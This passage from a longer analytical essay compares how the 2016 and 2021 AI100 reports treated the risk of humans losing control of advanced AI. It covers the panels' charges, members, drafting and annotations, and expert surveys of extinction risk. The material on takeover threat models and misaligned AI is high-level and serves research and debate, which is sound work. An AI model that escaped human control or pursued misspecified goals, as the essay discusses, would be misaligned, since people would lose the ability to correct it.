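In the report's *Conclusions*, the panel said it was "now urgent to think seriously" about the risks of AI. The reason was that AI was widely used and already exposing people to deception, discrimination and even physical harm, not that it was approaching human-like intelligence, which was still far off. The abstract gave much the same reason, that AI had moved from the laboratory into people's lives.

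One remark in the conclusion bears on control. The panel wrote that researchers should recognize that "complete autonomy is not the eventual goal for AI systems", and it wanted clear communication between human and automated decision-makers. Following that advice would make people less likely to lose control, but the panel did not say that full autonomy would be dangerous. It argued that people achieve more by working together and that AI should fit into that cooperation.

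### The annotations on the 2016 report

According to AI100, the second panel's charge included reflecting on the first report and noting what had changed. The panel did this by annotating the 2016 text. Julie Shah, an MIT roboticist who served on both panels, led the work. The notes appear online beside the original passages, and the 2021 report also lists them.

The annotators left the "imminent threat" sentence alone. They neither endorsed it nor qualified it, and they did the same with the other main statements about long-term risk, although they commented on passages close by:

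- **The "imminent threat" sentence.** Two sentences later, the 2016 panel had predicted "potentially profound positive impacts" from AI. The annotators wrote that they "remain similarly optimistic", but that worries about inequity and discrimination now coloured people's view of AI's future.
- **The warning about "fear and suspicion".** The 2016 panel had gone on to say what society could gain by approaching AI with a more open mind. The annotators were "less sanguine". They blamed an attitude of "build now, see if it helps later" for technology that had harmed vulnerable people and was hard to withdraw.
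- **The claim about superhuman robots.** In AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2021), this comes directly after a sentence saying that AI almost always improves health, safety and productivity. The annotators commented on safety in that sentence but not on the robots.
- **The forecast of gradual progress.** The passage remains in AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* (2021). The annotators commented two sentences later, where the 2016 panel had said that the measure of AI's success was its value to human lives.

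The second of these notes weakens part of the 2016 argument about fear. If people had released harmful products because they kept an open mind, some suspicion was reasonable. But the annotators were thinking of harm from ordinary products.

The annotators' silence on the threat sentence is hard to interpret. The 2021 panel said it had annotated places where comparing the two reports was "illuminating", so it did not necessarily agree with every passage it left without a note. But the annotators readily corrected the 2016 panel elsewhere. They called one prediction about self-driving cars "overly optimistic", and where the 2016 panel had hoped to prevent certain harms from emerging, they replied, "Arguably, they emerged." If the panel as a whole had thought the threat sentence was wrong or out of date, it could have said so in a note. The annotators also called the three policy recommendations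 of 2016, none of which mentions loss of control, "great suggestions".

The 2021 panel discussed control once, in a note on a phrase from the 2016 preface about computing systems "compatible with human cognition". The phrase reminded the panel of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which it described as being about how to give powerful AI systems objectives consistent with human values. The panel thought the 2016 text probably meant something more practical, that systems should work well with people. But it added that work on "the problem of keeping powerful AI systems under humanity's control" might best begin with building AI to augment human intelligence instead of replacing it. The note goes further than the sentence in the chapter on dangers, because it treats human control of powerful AI as a real problem and suggests where to start on it. Few readers will have found the note, since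 it is near the end of an 82-page document and comments on a routine phrase.

### A change of view or a brief acknowledgement?

The 2021 sentence on control is consistent with the 2016 conclusion, because AI could have posed no imminent threat in 2016 even if the consequences of losing control of it became more serious over the next five years. Any evidence that the panels' views changed must therefore come from how they treated the subject.

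The panels' treatment of losing control of AI changed somewhat between 2016 and 2021. The 2016 panel had attributed fears about advanced machines to films and the popular press. The 2021 panel listed loss of control among the dangers of AI in its own words, cited people who work on the problem, and made alignment a leading goal for the field. It therefore probably did not consider the whole subject science fiction.

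The 2021 panel did not treat loss of control as one of the main dangers. It did not argue how serious the problem was compared with the others, and it made no recommendation to address it. The panel also left it out of the summary, which is especially strong evidence because a summary contains what a panel wants readers to remember. When the annotators described how views had changed between the two reports, they wrote that many social and ethical harms were "no longer hypothetical" and noted that the reports used words such as "bias", "privacy" and "safety" differently. They did not mention a new assessment of long-term risk.

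The 2021 panel accepted control of AI as a legitimate research problem, but it devoted its report to present harms and reached no conclusion about existential risk.

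## How did the two panels differ in mandate, membership and drafting?

The Standing Committee asked the first panel to study a particular place and date, and the second to answer a list of questions. It also chose far more of the second panel's members from law and the social sciences. Each panel then had to agree on a single text with the committee.

### The 2015 charge

AI100's founders had expected to spend several years shaping the project before recruiting a panel. Grosz and Stone recall that within a few months AI was entering daily life and attracting public interest too quickly for that. The committee shortened the schedule. It first met in 2015, according to Nanowerk (2016), and had written the charge by August.

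That same summer, Grosz, the committee's chair, asked researchers at IJCAI, a large international AI conference, what a panel should study. Her slides listed all eighteen topics from Horvitz's framing memo, including "Loss of control of AI systems", and then covered six in more detail, including safety and autonomy but not loss of control. A slide about communicating with the public repeated the memo's question about whether anxiety over losing control might hold AI back. Grosz also gave the audience a group exercise, in which one of six groups was to identify a costly "(or catastrophic)" outcome of AI systems in use and ways to make it less likely.

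The committee considered several formats for the first study:

- a survey of AI's subfields and the state of each
- a close look at one technology, such as machine learning or natural language processing
- a study of one area of application, such as healthcare or transport

The committee instead chose a theme, "AI and Life in 2030", because the uses of AI would affect one another and arrive alongside many other changes in society. Grosz explained the choice in The Daily Texan's *UT professor leads first panel for 100 year artificial intelligence study* (2016). The committee wanted to avoid isolated topics and to place AI in the world, "because that's where you really see the impact happening". It picked cities because most people live in them and many AI technologies were likely to be used together there. It limited the study to North America because cities around the world differ too much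 for a small panel to cover in a year. None of the alternatives the committee has described was a study of advanced AI or its control.

In *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel*, Grosz, Altman and colleagues (2015) asked the panel to identify possible advances in AI over the next fifteen years and their influence on daily life, and to help shape the results for the better through deliberation about design and policy. The committee named ten aspects of life that AI might change, from work and transport to governance and people's perception of themselves. It warned that "surprises are also likely", including "unanticipated new AI competencies". The panel's forecast that techniques would improve without sudden jumps was therefore its own, not an assumption set by the committee.

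The panel also chose the eight areas of city life that fill most of the report. Its members used online brainstorming sessions to look for the areas where AI seemed most likely to make a difference to cities by 2030. They kept work, transport, healthcare and public safety from the committee's ten examples, and added education, entertainment and home robots. They gave no section to the environment or urban planning, which the committee had also named. The panel evidently felt free to depart from the committee's examples, but a section on systems more capable than people would not have met its 2030 criterion unless members expected such systems within fifteen years.

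The committee had dropped defence earlier. Grosz's conference slides listed "public safety and defense" as a possible area of study, but the committee then decided military uses did not belong in a report on city life. Stone told The Daily Texan that later studies might take them up.

The panel could write about dangers, since the charge included the ethical and policy challenges that new AI would raise. Nothing in the published descriptions of the charge refers to loss of control. The committee did not mention it in the abstract, nor did Grosz and Stone in their longer paraphrase. Horvitz left it out when he summarised the charge on a slide in December 2016, though he had listed it among his own original topics a few slides earlier. Grosz and Stone describe the focus on specialised systems as a deliberate alternative to discussing "generalized intelligence", which they considered much further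 from realisation. Grosz also doubted long forecasts. "We cannot predict even 50 years in the future, let alone a hundred years," she told the student newspaper.

The 2016 report was also intended partly to counter outside perceptions of AI and the hype around it, according to AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (January 2021), which covered a conference session with Stone, Altman and others involved in the project. Grosz and Stone likewise hoped to replace ideas rooted in science fiction with a realistic basis for debate. This aim gave the panel a reason to mention frightening scenarios and correct them, but did not require it to investigate them.

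### The 2019 charge and its questions

Some readers of the first report complained that its panel had been too narrow. In response, the committee funded two workshops in 2019, chosen from more than 100 proposals. "Prediction in Practice" examined software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. "Coding Caring" examined AI in the care of patients and older people. The committee drew on both when it wrote the second panel's charge that summer, more than a year before the panel started work in autumn 2020.

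The committee called the charge "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions" and extended its scope to the whole world. According to AI100, the committee wanted to set a precedent that later panels could follow, and it took up Horvitz's remark that it takes at least two points to define a line. It therefore wrote twelve standing questions, which in paraphrase are:

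1. Which pictures show important progress in AI and its influence?
2. What are the most important advances?
3. What are the most inspiring unsolved challenges?
4. How far have researchers come in understanding human intelligence?
5. What are the prospects for more general AI?
6. How have public feelings about AI changed, and how should experts inform people?
7. What should governments do to ensure that people develop and use AI responsibly?
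8. What should universities and companies each contribute to developing AI and studying its effects?
9. What are the most promising opportunities?
10. What are the most pressing dangers?
11. How has AI affected socioeconomic relationships?
12. Does it work, in the long run, to build human ways of thinking into AI systems?

Two more questions came from the workshops, one about AI-driven predictions in high-stakes public decisions and one about AI that gives physical and emotional care. The committee also asked the panel to reflect on the 2016 report.

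The tenth question made dangers a required subject, which they had not been in 2015. The panel had to decide which dangers to include and could hardly confine them to a few lines of an executive summary. But the committee asked for the most "pressing" ones, a word that favours harms already under way. In the fifth question, it invited a forecast about general AI but did not ask what would follow if it arrived. Only the twelfth question mentions the long run, and it concerns engineering methods. None of the fourteen questions is about loss of control, although Horvitz's memo already contained several that the committee could have adapted.

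The second charge also had no target year. The annotators of 2021 wrote that the first report was about life in 2030, while much of the second was about life in 2021. They thought the difference was partly superficial, since both panels started from the technology of their day and tried to extrapolate. Michael Littman, the computer scientist who chaired the second panel, seems to have welcomed the focus on the present. He called the report a "time capsule" in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), and he wanted it to capture what was on people's minds at the time.

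The committee's preface describes the questions as suggestions. The panel answered them all but could also go beyond them. None of the questions mentions military AI, for example, yet the panel wrote a case study on autonomous weapons in its answer about governments. It could likewise have written one on losing control of an advanced system. The workshops, however, had already directed attention and space to ordinary uses of AI. The answers to the two workshop questions fill about eight pages of the 2021 report, compared with three for the chapter on dangers.

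### The members

The table below sorts members by their main professional work. "Technical AI" covers people who design or study AI algorithms, including those for robots, language and vision. "Other fields" covers everyone else, including people who study AI's effects on society. The 2021 report has a short biography of each member, but the 2016 report gives only employers, so the table sorts the first panel by academic field.

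| | 2016 panel | 2021 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI | 13 | 8 |
| Other fields | 4 | 9 |
| Employed mainly by a university | 13 | 12 |
| Employed mainly by a company | 3 | 3 |
| Employed mainly by a non-profit research institute | 1 | 1 |
| No employer given | 0 | 1 |
| Working outside the United States | 3 | 5 |
| Took part in the AAAI panel of 2008–09 | 5 | 1 |

Nine of the 2016 panel's thirteen technical members worked mainly at universities: Stone, Milind Tambe, Julie Shah, David Parkes, Kevin Leyton-Brown, Sarit Kraus, Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan, Julia Hirschberg and Greg Hager. Rodney Brooks, Astro Teller, Ece Kamar and Oren Etzioni worked elsewhere. The panel's other four members were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the legal scholar Ryan Calo, the political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian and William Press, who works on computational biology and statistics. Press is the hardest to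 classify, and counting him as technical would leave only three members from other fields.

In 2021 the eight technical members were Littman, Craig Boutilier, Finale Doshi-Velez, Charles Isbell, Hiroaki Kitano, Melanie Mitchell, Shah and Toby Walsh. The remaining nine came from a wide range of fields:

- Ifeoma Ajunwa and Karen Levy, who both trained in sociology and law
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law with a doctorate in economics
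- Guy Berger, an economist at LinkedIn
- Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation
- Morgan Currie, who studies data and automation in the welfare state
- Steven Sloman, a cognitive psychologist
- Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology
- Terah Lyons, a technology policy specialist who had worked in the White House

Currie and Levy had each helped to organise one of the preparatory workshops.

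In Brown University's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021), Littman described the panel as "almost half social scientists and half computer science people". This fits the table if Vallor and Lyons do not count as social scientists.

The two panels' members differed mainly in discipline. Companies employed three members of each panel: Brooks at Rethink Robotics, Kamar at Microsoft Research and Teller at Google's experimental laboratory X on the first, and Berger, Boutilier at Google and Kitano at Sony on the second. Neither panel included an employee of DeepMind or OpenAI, the two best-known companies trying to build general AI, although OpenAI did not yet exist when the first panel started.

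Grosz and Stone had wanted the first panel to vary in specialty, region, gender and career stage, but they concede that it was "less geographically and field diverse than ideal" and blame the rushed schedule. Fourteen of its seventeen members worked in the United States. Littman told The Brown Daily Herald that having people from other fields on the second panel made room for a more basic question about AI programs, "What should these programs even be?"

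In the abstract that accompanies the 2021 report, AI100 calls all seventeen authors "deeply rooted in AI research". Their biographies support this for the eight technical members and, more loosely, for scholars such as Ajunwa, who directs a research programme on AI and decision-making, and Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI. The description is harder to justify for some others. Sloman's biography is about human reasoning and doesn't mention AI, Berger analysed LinkedIn's data on jobs and skills, and Lyons had made her career in policy, not research. The phrase makes sense only if AI research includes expertise on the people and institutions that AI affects. Littman held that broader view and was pleased that people in many different areas "are rightly considered AI experts".

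The Standing Committee also came to include more disciplines. Only one of its first seven members, Deirdre Mulligan, came from law and policy. By 2021 it had thirteen members, including Brynjolfsson, the anthropologist Mary Gray, the philosopher Patrick Lin and the sociologist Judy Wajcman.

Several people connected the two reports. Shah was the only member of both panels. Stone chaired the first panel and then, as chair of the Standing Committee, oversaw the second. Brynjolfsson also moved from the first panel to the committee, and Tambe served on the committee during 2018. Grosz and Altman were on the committee for both reports, but Horvitz left it in 2019.

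The 2021 study panel had a much weaker link than its predecessor to the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which had doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems. Boutilier was the only member of the 2021 panel who had been at the AAAI panel's Asilomar meeting. The link remained stronger on the committee, because Stone, Grosz and McIlraith had all taken part in the AAAI panel.

### What members had written about long-term risk

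Some members of both panels had taken public positions on advanced AI before they served, and most of those positions were sceptical.

Brooks was the most outspoken member of the 2016 panel. In a November 2014 blog post, *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat*, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in a magazine article the next month that AI would empower people, not exterminate them. After the report came out, he also surveyed AI researchers about superintelligence. Calo had examined a more practical question in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), which was how the law should deal with robots that behave in useful but unpredictable ways. The report takes up a similar question in its passage on courts and unforeseeable injuries.

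At least one member of the 2016 panel, Brynjolfsson, had ties to people who took existential risk seriously. He sat with Bostrom, Russell, Hawking and Musk on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2015 open letter. Board membership is weak evidence of what he believed, and his own best-known work was on jobs and productivity.

Among the second panel's members, Littman had set out his view in January 2015 in a Live Science opinion article, *"Rise of the Machines" Is Not a Likely Future*. He considered the idea that superintelligent machines would enslave or destroy humanity pure science fiction, and he did not want fear to guide AI research. Mitchell made a more developed argument in the *New York Times* in October 2019, responding to Russell's *Human Compatible*. She doubted that a machine could be superintelligent in the way Russell feared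 and still lack the common sense to understand what people wanted from it. This resembles Brooks's objection, and Russell's reply to Brooks applies to it too.

Walsh's paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gave several reasons why machines might not improve themselves explosively, including diminishing returns and the limits that computational complexity imposes. He still thought human-level AI was possible. His book *2062* (2018) is named after the year by which experts he had surveyed expected machines to match people. He had also helped publish an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

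Hadfield came closest to working on the technical problem. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), she and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared a misspecified objective to a contract that fails to cover every situation. People who write contracts rely on courts, customs and shared expectations to fill the gaps. An AI system given a literal goal has none of these, so Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell suggested that designers would have to build in some equivalent. Hadfield had also advised OpenAI on policy. Horowitz had worked on a different catastrophic risk, the effect of AI and autonomous systems on the stability of nuclear deterrence.

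Neither panel had a specialist in existential risk. None of the seventeen biographies from 2021 gives it or loss of control as a main subject, and none of the 2016 members had built a career on either. Neither panel included Bostrom, Russell or Soares, or any of their close colleagues apart from Hadfield. The second panel had members who knew the alignment problem well, which the first arguably did not, but judging by their publications, its members were no more worried about superintelligence than their predecessors. Littman, Mitchell and Walsh had argued against the more alarming forecasts, and most members of both panels appear to have published nothing substantial on the subject.

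### How the panels wrote their reports

The 2016 panel had about ten months. According to Grosz and Stone, its work had four stages:

1. After starting in mid-autumn 2015, members held online brainstorming sessions to settle the topics.
2. In February 2016 they met in person at the annual AAAI conference and spent a full day drafting sections.
3. They revised the drafts repeatedly to make them accessible to the public.
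4. In July they met again, at IJCAI, and chose the main messages. (Grosz and Stone date this meeting to 2017, which must be a slip, since the report came out in September 2016.)

The Standing Committee also helped shape the text. In the acknowledgements, the panel thanked the committee for its "valuable input" and Grosz for "mediating between two large, very passionate committees", a role it called unenviable. The panel did not say what the two groups, of seven and seventeen people, disagreed about. It also thanked Kerry Tremain, an editor from outside the panel, for his part in an "extensive editing and polishing process".

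The sentences on long-term risk are mostly in the executive summary and the overview, which are usually the most polished parts of a report. AI100 has not published the drafts, the committee's comments or any minutes, so there is no public record of whether the "imminent threat" sentence was in the February drafts, whether a committee member asked for it, or who added "or probably even possible" to the sentence about superhuman robots.

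The second panel worked from autumn 2020 until September 2021 and never met in person because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its members wrote a separate answer to each question, with a short summary of each at the front. This structure makes it easier for later panels to compare answers, but it puts general AI, alignment, government and dangers in separate chapters, although these subjects belong together. The report credits Shah with leading the annotations but does not identify who wrote each answer, so readers cannot tell who wrote the sentence about losing meaningful control or whether Hadfield contributed to it.

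Stone told The Brown Daily Herald that Littman had been the committee's first choice as chair, in part because he was able to "reconcile different views and perspectives". The acknowledgements in the panel's report also credit Stone with negotiating "clever solutions" to "not-uncommon" differences of opinion. In his founding memo, Horvitz had made assembling and tracking the studies a key responsibility of the committee. By 2021 its members were also helping to decide how a panel phrased its conclusions, and the panel thanked them for comments on "everything from tone to detailed word choices".

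One of the second panel's tasks was to comment on the 2016 report, which Stone and Shah had helped write. Shah led this work, and Stone helped oversee it. The annotators did criticise the 2016 text, sometimes sharply, and nobody has published evidence that either Stone or Shah softened a note. Their involvement in both the report and the annotations could still be relevant to why the annotators passed over the "imminent threat" sentence.

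Hillary Rosner gave the second panel writing and editorial support, with help from Philip Higgs and Stephen Miller. The panel also thanked twenty-two outside colleagues for advice on technical issues "such as the use of AI in healthcare". It named nobody from Russell's centre among them, though it cited the centre's progress report when discussing misspecified objectives. Neither report describes formal peer review by outside experts.

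### Disagreement and consensus

Littman remembered less conflict than he had expected. He picked out military AI as especially controversial, with some members seeing a useful tool and others wanting a ban. He did not name them, but the panel included both Walsh, whose open letter opposed autonomous weapons, and Horowitz, who had worked in the US Department of Defense. Littman said that outspoken advocates on each side had found common ground. The newspaper quotes a passage from the report that supporters and opponents of a ban could both accept. In it, the panel wrote that greater military use of AI "appears inevitable" in areas such as training, logistics and surveillance, and that governments would need the expertise to make it safe.

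Littman did not mention any dispute about long-term risk in that interview. The members may have agreed about it or spent little time on it. Sloman recalled only that the panel had spent a "fair amount of time discussing ethical issues".

Neither report records a vote, a level of confidence or a dissenting opinion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, attaches terms such as "high confidence" to its main findings so that readers can distinguish firm conclusions from tentative ones. An AI100 panel publishes a single text under all seventeen names. In 2016, Brooks, who thought the danger was centuries away if it existed at all, therefore signed the same sentence as Brynjolfsson, who advised an institute that was campaigning for research on it. Both could accept the sentence, but readers cannot tell from it how far apart the two men may have been on everything after 2030.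 Members of the 2021 panel with different views, such as Mitchell and Hadfield, could sign its sentence on control just as easily.

Brown University's press office described the second panel's view in firmer terms than the panel had. It announced that the panel did not foresee a "dystopian scenario" of superintelligent machines seizing power, and that the real dangers were "a bit more subtle". The panel had written no such conclusion. The university's writer may have inferred it from the panel's remarks on general AI and public fears, or from talking to Littman, who had published similar views. The announcement did not mention the panel's sentence about losing meaningful control.

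## Did the reports reflect what AI researchers thought?

Seventeen people signed each AI100 report, out of many thousands who work on AI. Attempts to measure opinion across the field included a poll that Oren Etzioni, a member of the first panel, published in the same month as the 2016 report.

### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question poll to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are people the association has honoured for contributions to AI, usually over a decade or more. The poll gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty replied, or 41 per cent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists their answers:

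| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups and reported that 92 per cent of the fellows put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also quoted some of the fellows' comments, which BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprinted. One fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries, "But not never." Another called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump.

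### The reply from Dafoe and Russell

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom also thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late arrival dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same figures could have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

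For evidence about danger, Dafoe and Russell used a survey from 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. It asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then gave the probability of each of five long-run outcomes for humanity, adding up to 100 per cent, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". One of the four groups surveyed was the hundred most-cited living AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the researchers in that group who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect would be bad or extremely bad.

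That figure is less alarming than it may sound, because only 29 of the hundred replied and an outcome could be bad on balance without threatening anyone's survival. On average, those who replied gave existential catastrophe a probability of 8 per cent and the two good outcomes a combined 60 per cent. The answers depended heavily on which experts Müller and Bostrom asked. People who had attended conferences on general AI gave existential catastrophe an average of 24 per cent, while members of a Greek association of AI researchers gave it 6 per cent.

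Computer scientists disagreed in a similar way in the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll from that time, in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial".

In his response on 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not answer the objection that his poll was only about timing. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over fifty or a hundred years or more, so his disagreement with Russell was partly about how soon people should start worrying.

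### Does the reply apply to the AI100 report?

The reply does not refute the AI100 panel's best-known sentence. The panel's report covered the years up to 2030, and it denied only that AI was an imminent threat. None of the eighty fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and only six expected it within twenty-five. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. He and Russell could have accepted the panel's forecast without changing their minds about the danger.

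The objection does apply to anyone who reads "not imminent" as "not a threat". Etzioni interpreted his poll that way, but the AI100 panel did not explicitly make that inference.

Etzioni's poll itself is evidence against the panel's claim that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, because three quarters of the fellows thought superintelligence would come eventually. The panel may have meant only robots, but readers who took its claim as the field's view of superhuman AI were misled. Dafoe and Russell also gave a historical reason for caution about such claims. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

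AAAI sent out the poll about four months before the AI100 panel chose its main messages. If Etzioni had the answers by then, he could have offered them to his colleagues as evidence on timing, but the report cites no opinion surveys.

### The surveys led by Katja Grace

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a series of surveys that include direct questions about danger. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and collected the answers in May and June 2016, while the AI100 panel was still revising its report.

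The survey asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist one day. Respondents then gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". The researchers were hopeful overall, with median probabilities of 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome, 25 per cent for a good one and 5 per cent for the worst.

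Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The main results are now historical, since AI has advanced a great deal since the last of them:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
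| Year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The 2016 panel's forecast can be roughly checked against these figures. The 2016 respondents collectively gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving within nine years. Multiplying that by the 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome gives a 0.5 per cent (1 in 200) chance that such machines arrive by about 2025 and eventually lead to disaster. The calculation is crude because it combines two separate answers and assumes that early arrival would be no more dangerous than late arrival. Still, it suggests that the panel agreed with other AI researchers that a catastrophe by 2030 was very unlikely. Few people would board an aircraft with a 1 in 200 chance of crashing, however, so it is debatable whether such a risk is "no cause for concern".

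The panel disagreed with its colleagues much more about the longer term. At least half of the 2016 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5 per cent or more. If AI100 had drawn seventeen panel members at random from these respondents, it could have expected eight or nine to hold that view. A reader of the 2016 report would not guess that so many machine-learning researchers held it.

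Grace did not run a survey in 2021. The closest comparable survey is from 2019, when Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to researchers from the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives that survey's median for an extremely bad outcome as 2 per cent, based on 524 replies. The median was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2022, so these figures do not suggest that researchers as a whole had become more afraid of catastrophe by the time the second panel met.

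But researchers had become more interested in safety. The share who wanted safety research prioritized more rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Respondents in 2022 also rated Russell's problem of misspecified objectives as more important, more urgent and harder than those in 2016 had. The second AI100 panel likewise gave alignment more attention than the first, but it reached no new conclusion about human survival.

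The 2023 survey also gives some support to the second panel's emphasis on present harms. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86 per cent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next, at 79 per cent. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals was not among the top five.

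A researcher could worry most about deepfakes, because they are certain to do harm, and still give extinction a 5 per cent chance. In 2023, 54 per cent of survey respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The second panel's ranking of dangers was therefore defensible, but its chapter omitted other researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction.

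### Who answers, and how the wording matters

Critics of these surveys have asked whether worried researchers are more likely to reply. In 2023, about 1,570 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. They were a majority of those who answered, but less than a tenth of the roughly 18,500 researchers the team had contacted. Any claim about the whole field depends on the researchers who did not reply having similar views.

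In October 2025, Grace defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team offered participants $50, which would attract people with no special interest in risk. About 95 per cent of those who started reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Only 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 per cent.

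These checks make it unlikely that a small group of activists produced the result, but they cannot rule out every difference between people who reply and people who don't. Women, for example, replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but the sample included too few women for this to change the result much.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, using nearly the same question about extinction that Grace had asked researchers. The respondents were self-selected, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' figure.

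The wording of the question also affects the answer. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave different respondents three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
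| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

The third version, which is the closest to the second AI100 panel's sentence about losing control, had the highest median. The results for 2022, the year after that panel reported, were the same, at 5 per cent for AI advances in general and 10 per cent for loss of control. These probabilities are inconsistent, because extinction caused by uncontrollable AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances and so can't be more likely. Naming a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

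Forecasts of timing are just as sensitive to wording. In the same survey, respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. The dates are almost seventy years apart, though the two events are nearly the same. Individual researchers also disagreed widely. A Slate Star Codex post on the 2016 survey noted that several experts were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20 per cent or less by 2100.

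Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is therefore not a measurement of the risk. The surveys do show that concern about extinction was common among working AI researchers and was not confined to films and the popular press, where the 2016 panel had placed it.

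### Why a median differs from an agreed text

Suppose a panel has seventeen members. Four of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and the other thirteen put it at 0.1 per cent. There are several ways to summarise their opinion:

- **The median is 0.1 per cent.** If the members line up in order of their estimates, the ninth is one of the thirteen.
- **The mean is about 2.4 per cent.** The sum is (4 × 10 + 13 × 0.1) ÷ 17. This is 24 times the median, and none of the members believes it.
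- **The share who see a serious risk is 24 per cent.** That is four members out of seventeen.
- **The agreed text is whatever wording all seventeen will sign.** It has no fixed relation to any of these numbers.

All seventeen members could sign a statement that AI is not an imminent threat, provided the four worried members expect the danger to come later. They could also all sign a statement that experts disagree about a possible catastrophe and that governments should fund research on it. Both statements would reflect the members' views but give readers opposite impressions. Which one the panel chooses depends on who writes the draft, what the panel was asked to do and how hard the minority argues.

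The summaries also change differently when members revise their estimates. If the four worried members raised theirs from 10 to 50 per cent, the mean would rise to nearly 12 per cent and the median would stay at 0.1 per cent. If instead five of the other thirteen raised theirs to 10 per cent, the median would rise to 10 per cent, because nine of the seventeen would now give that estimate. The agreed sentence might not change in either case, since everyone could still sign it.

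For this reason, neither the similarity between the two AI100 reports on existential risk nor a difference in their wording is good evidence of whether researchers' opinions changed.

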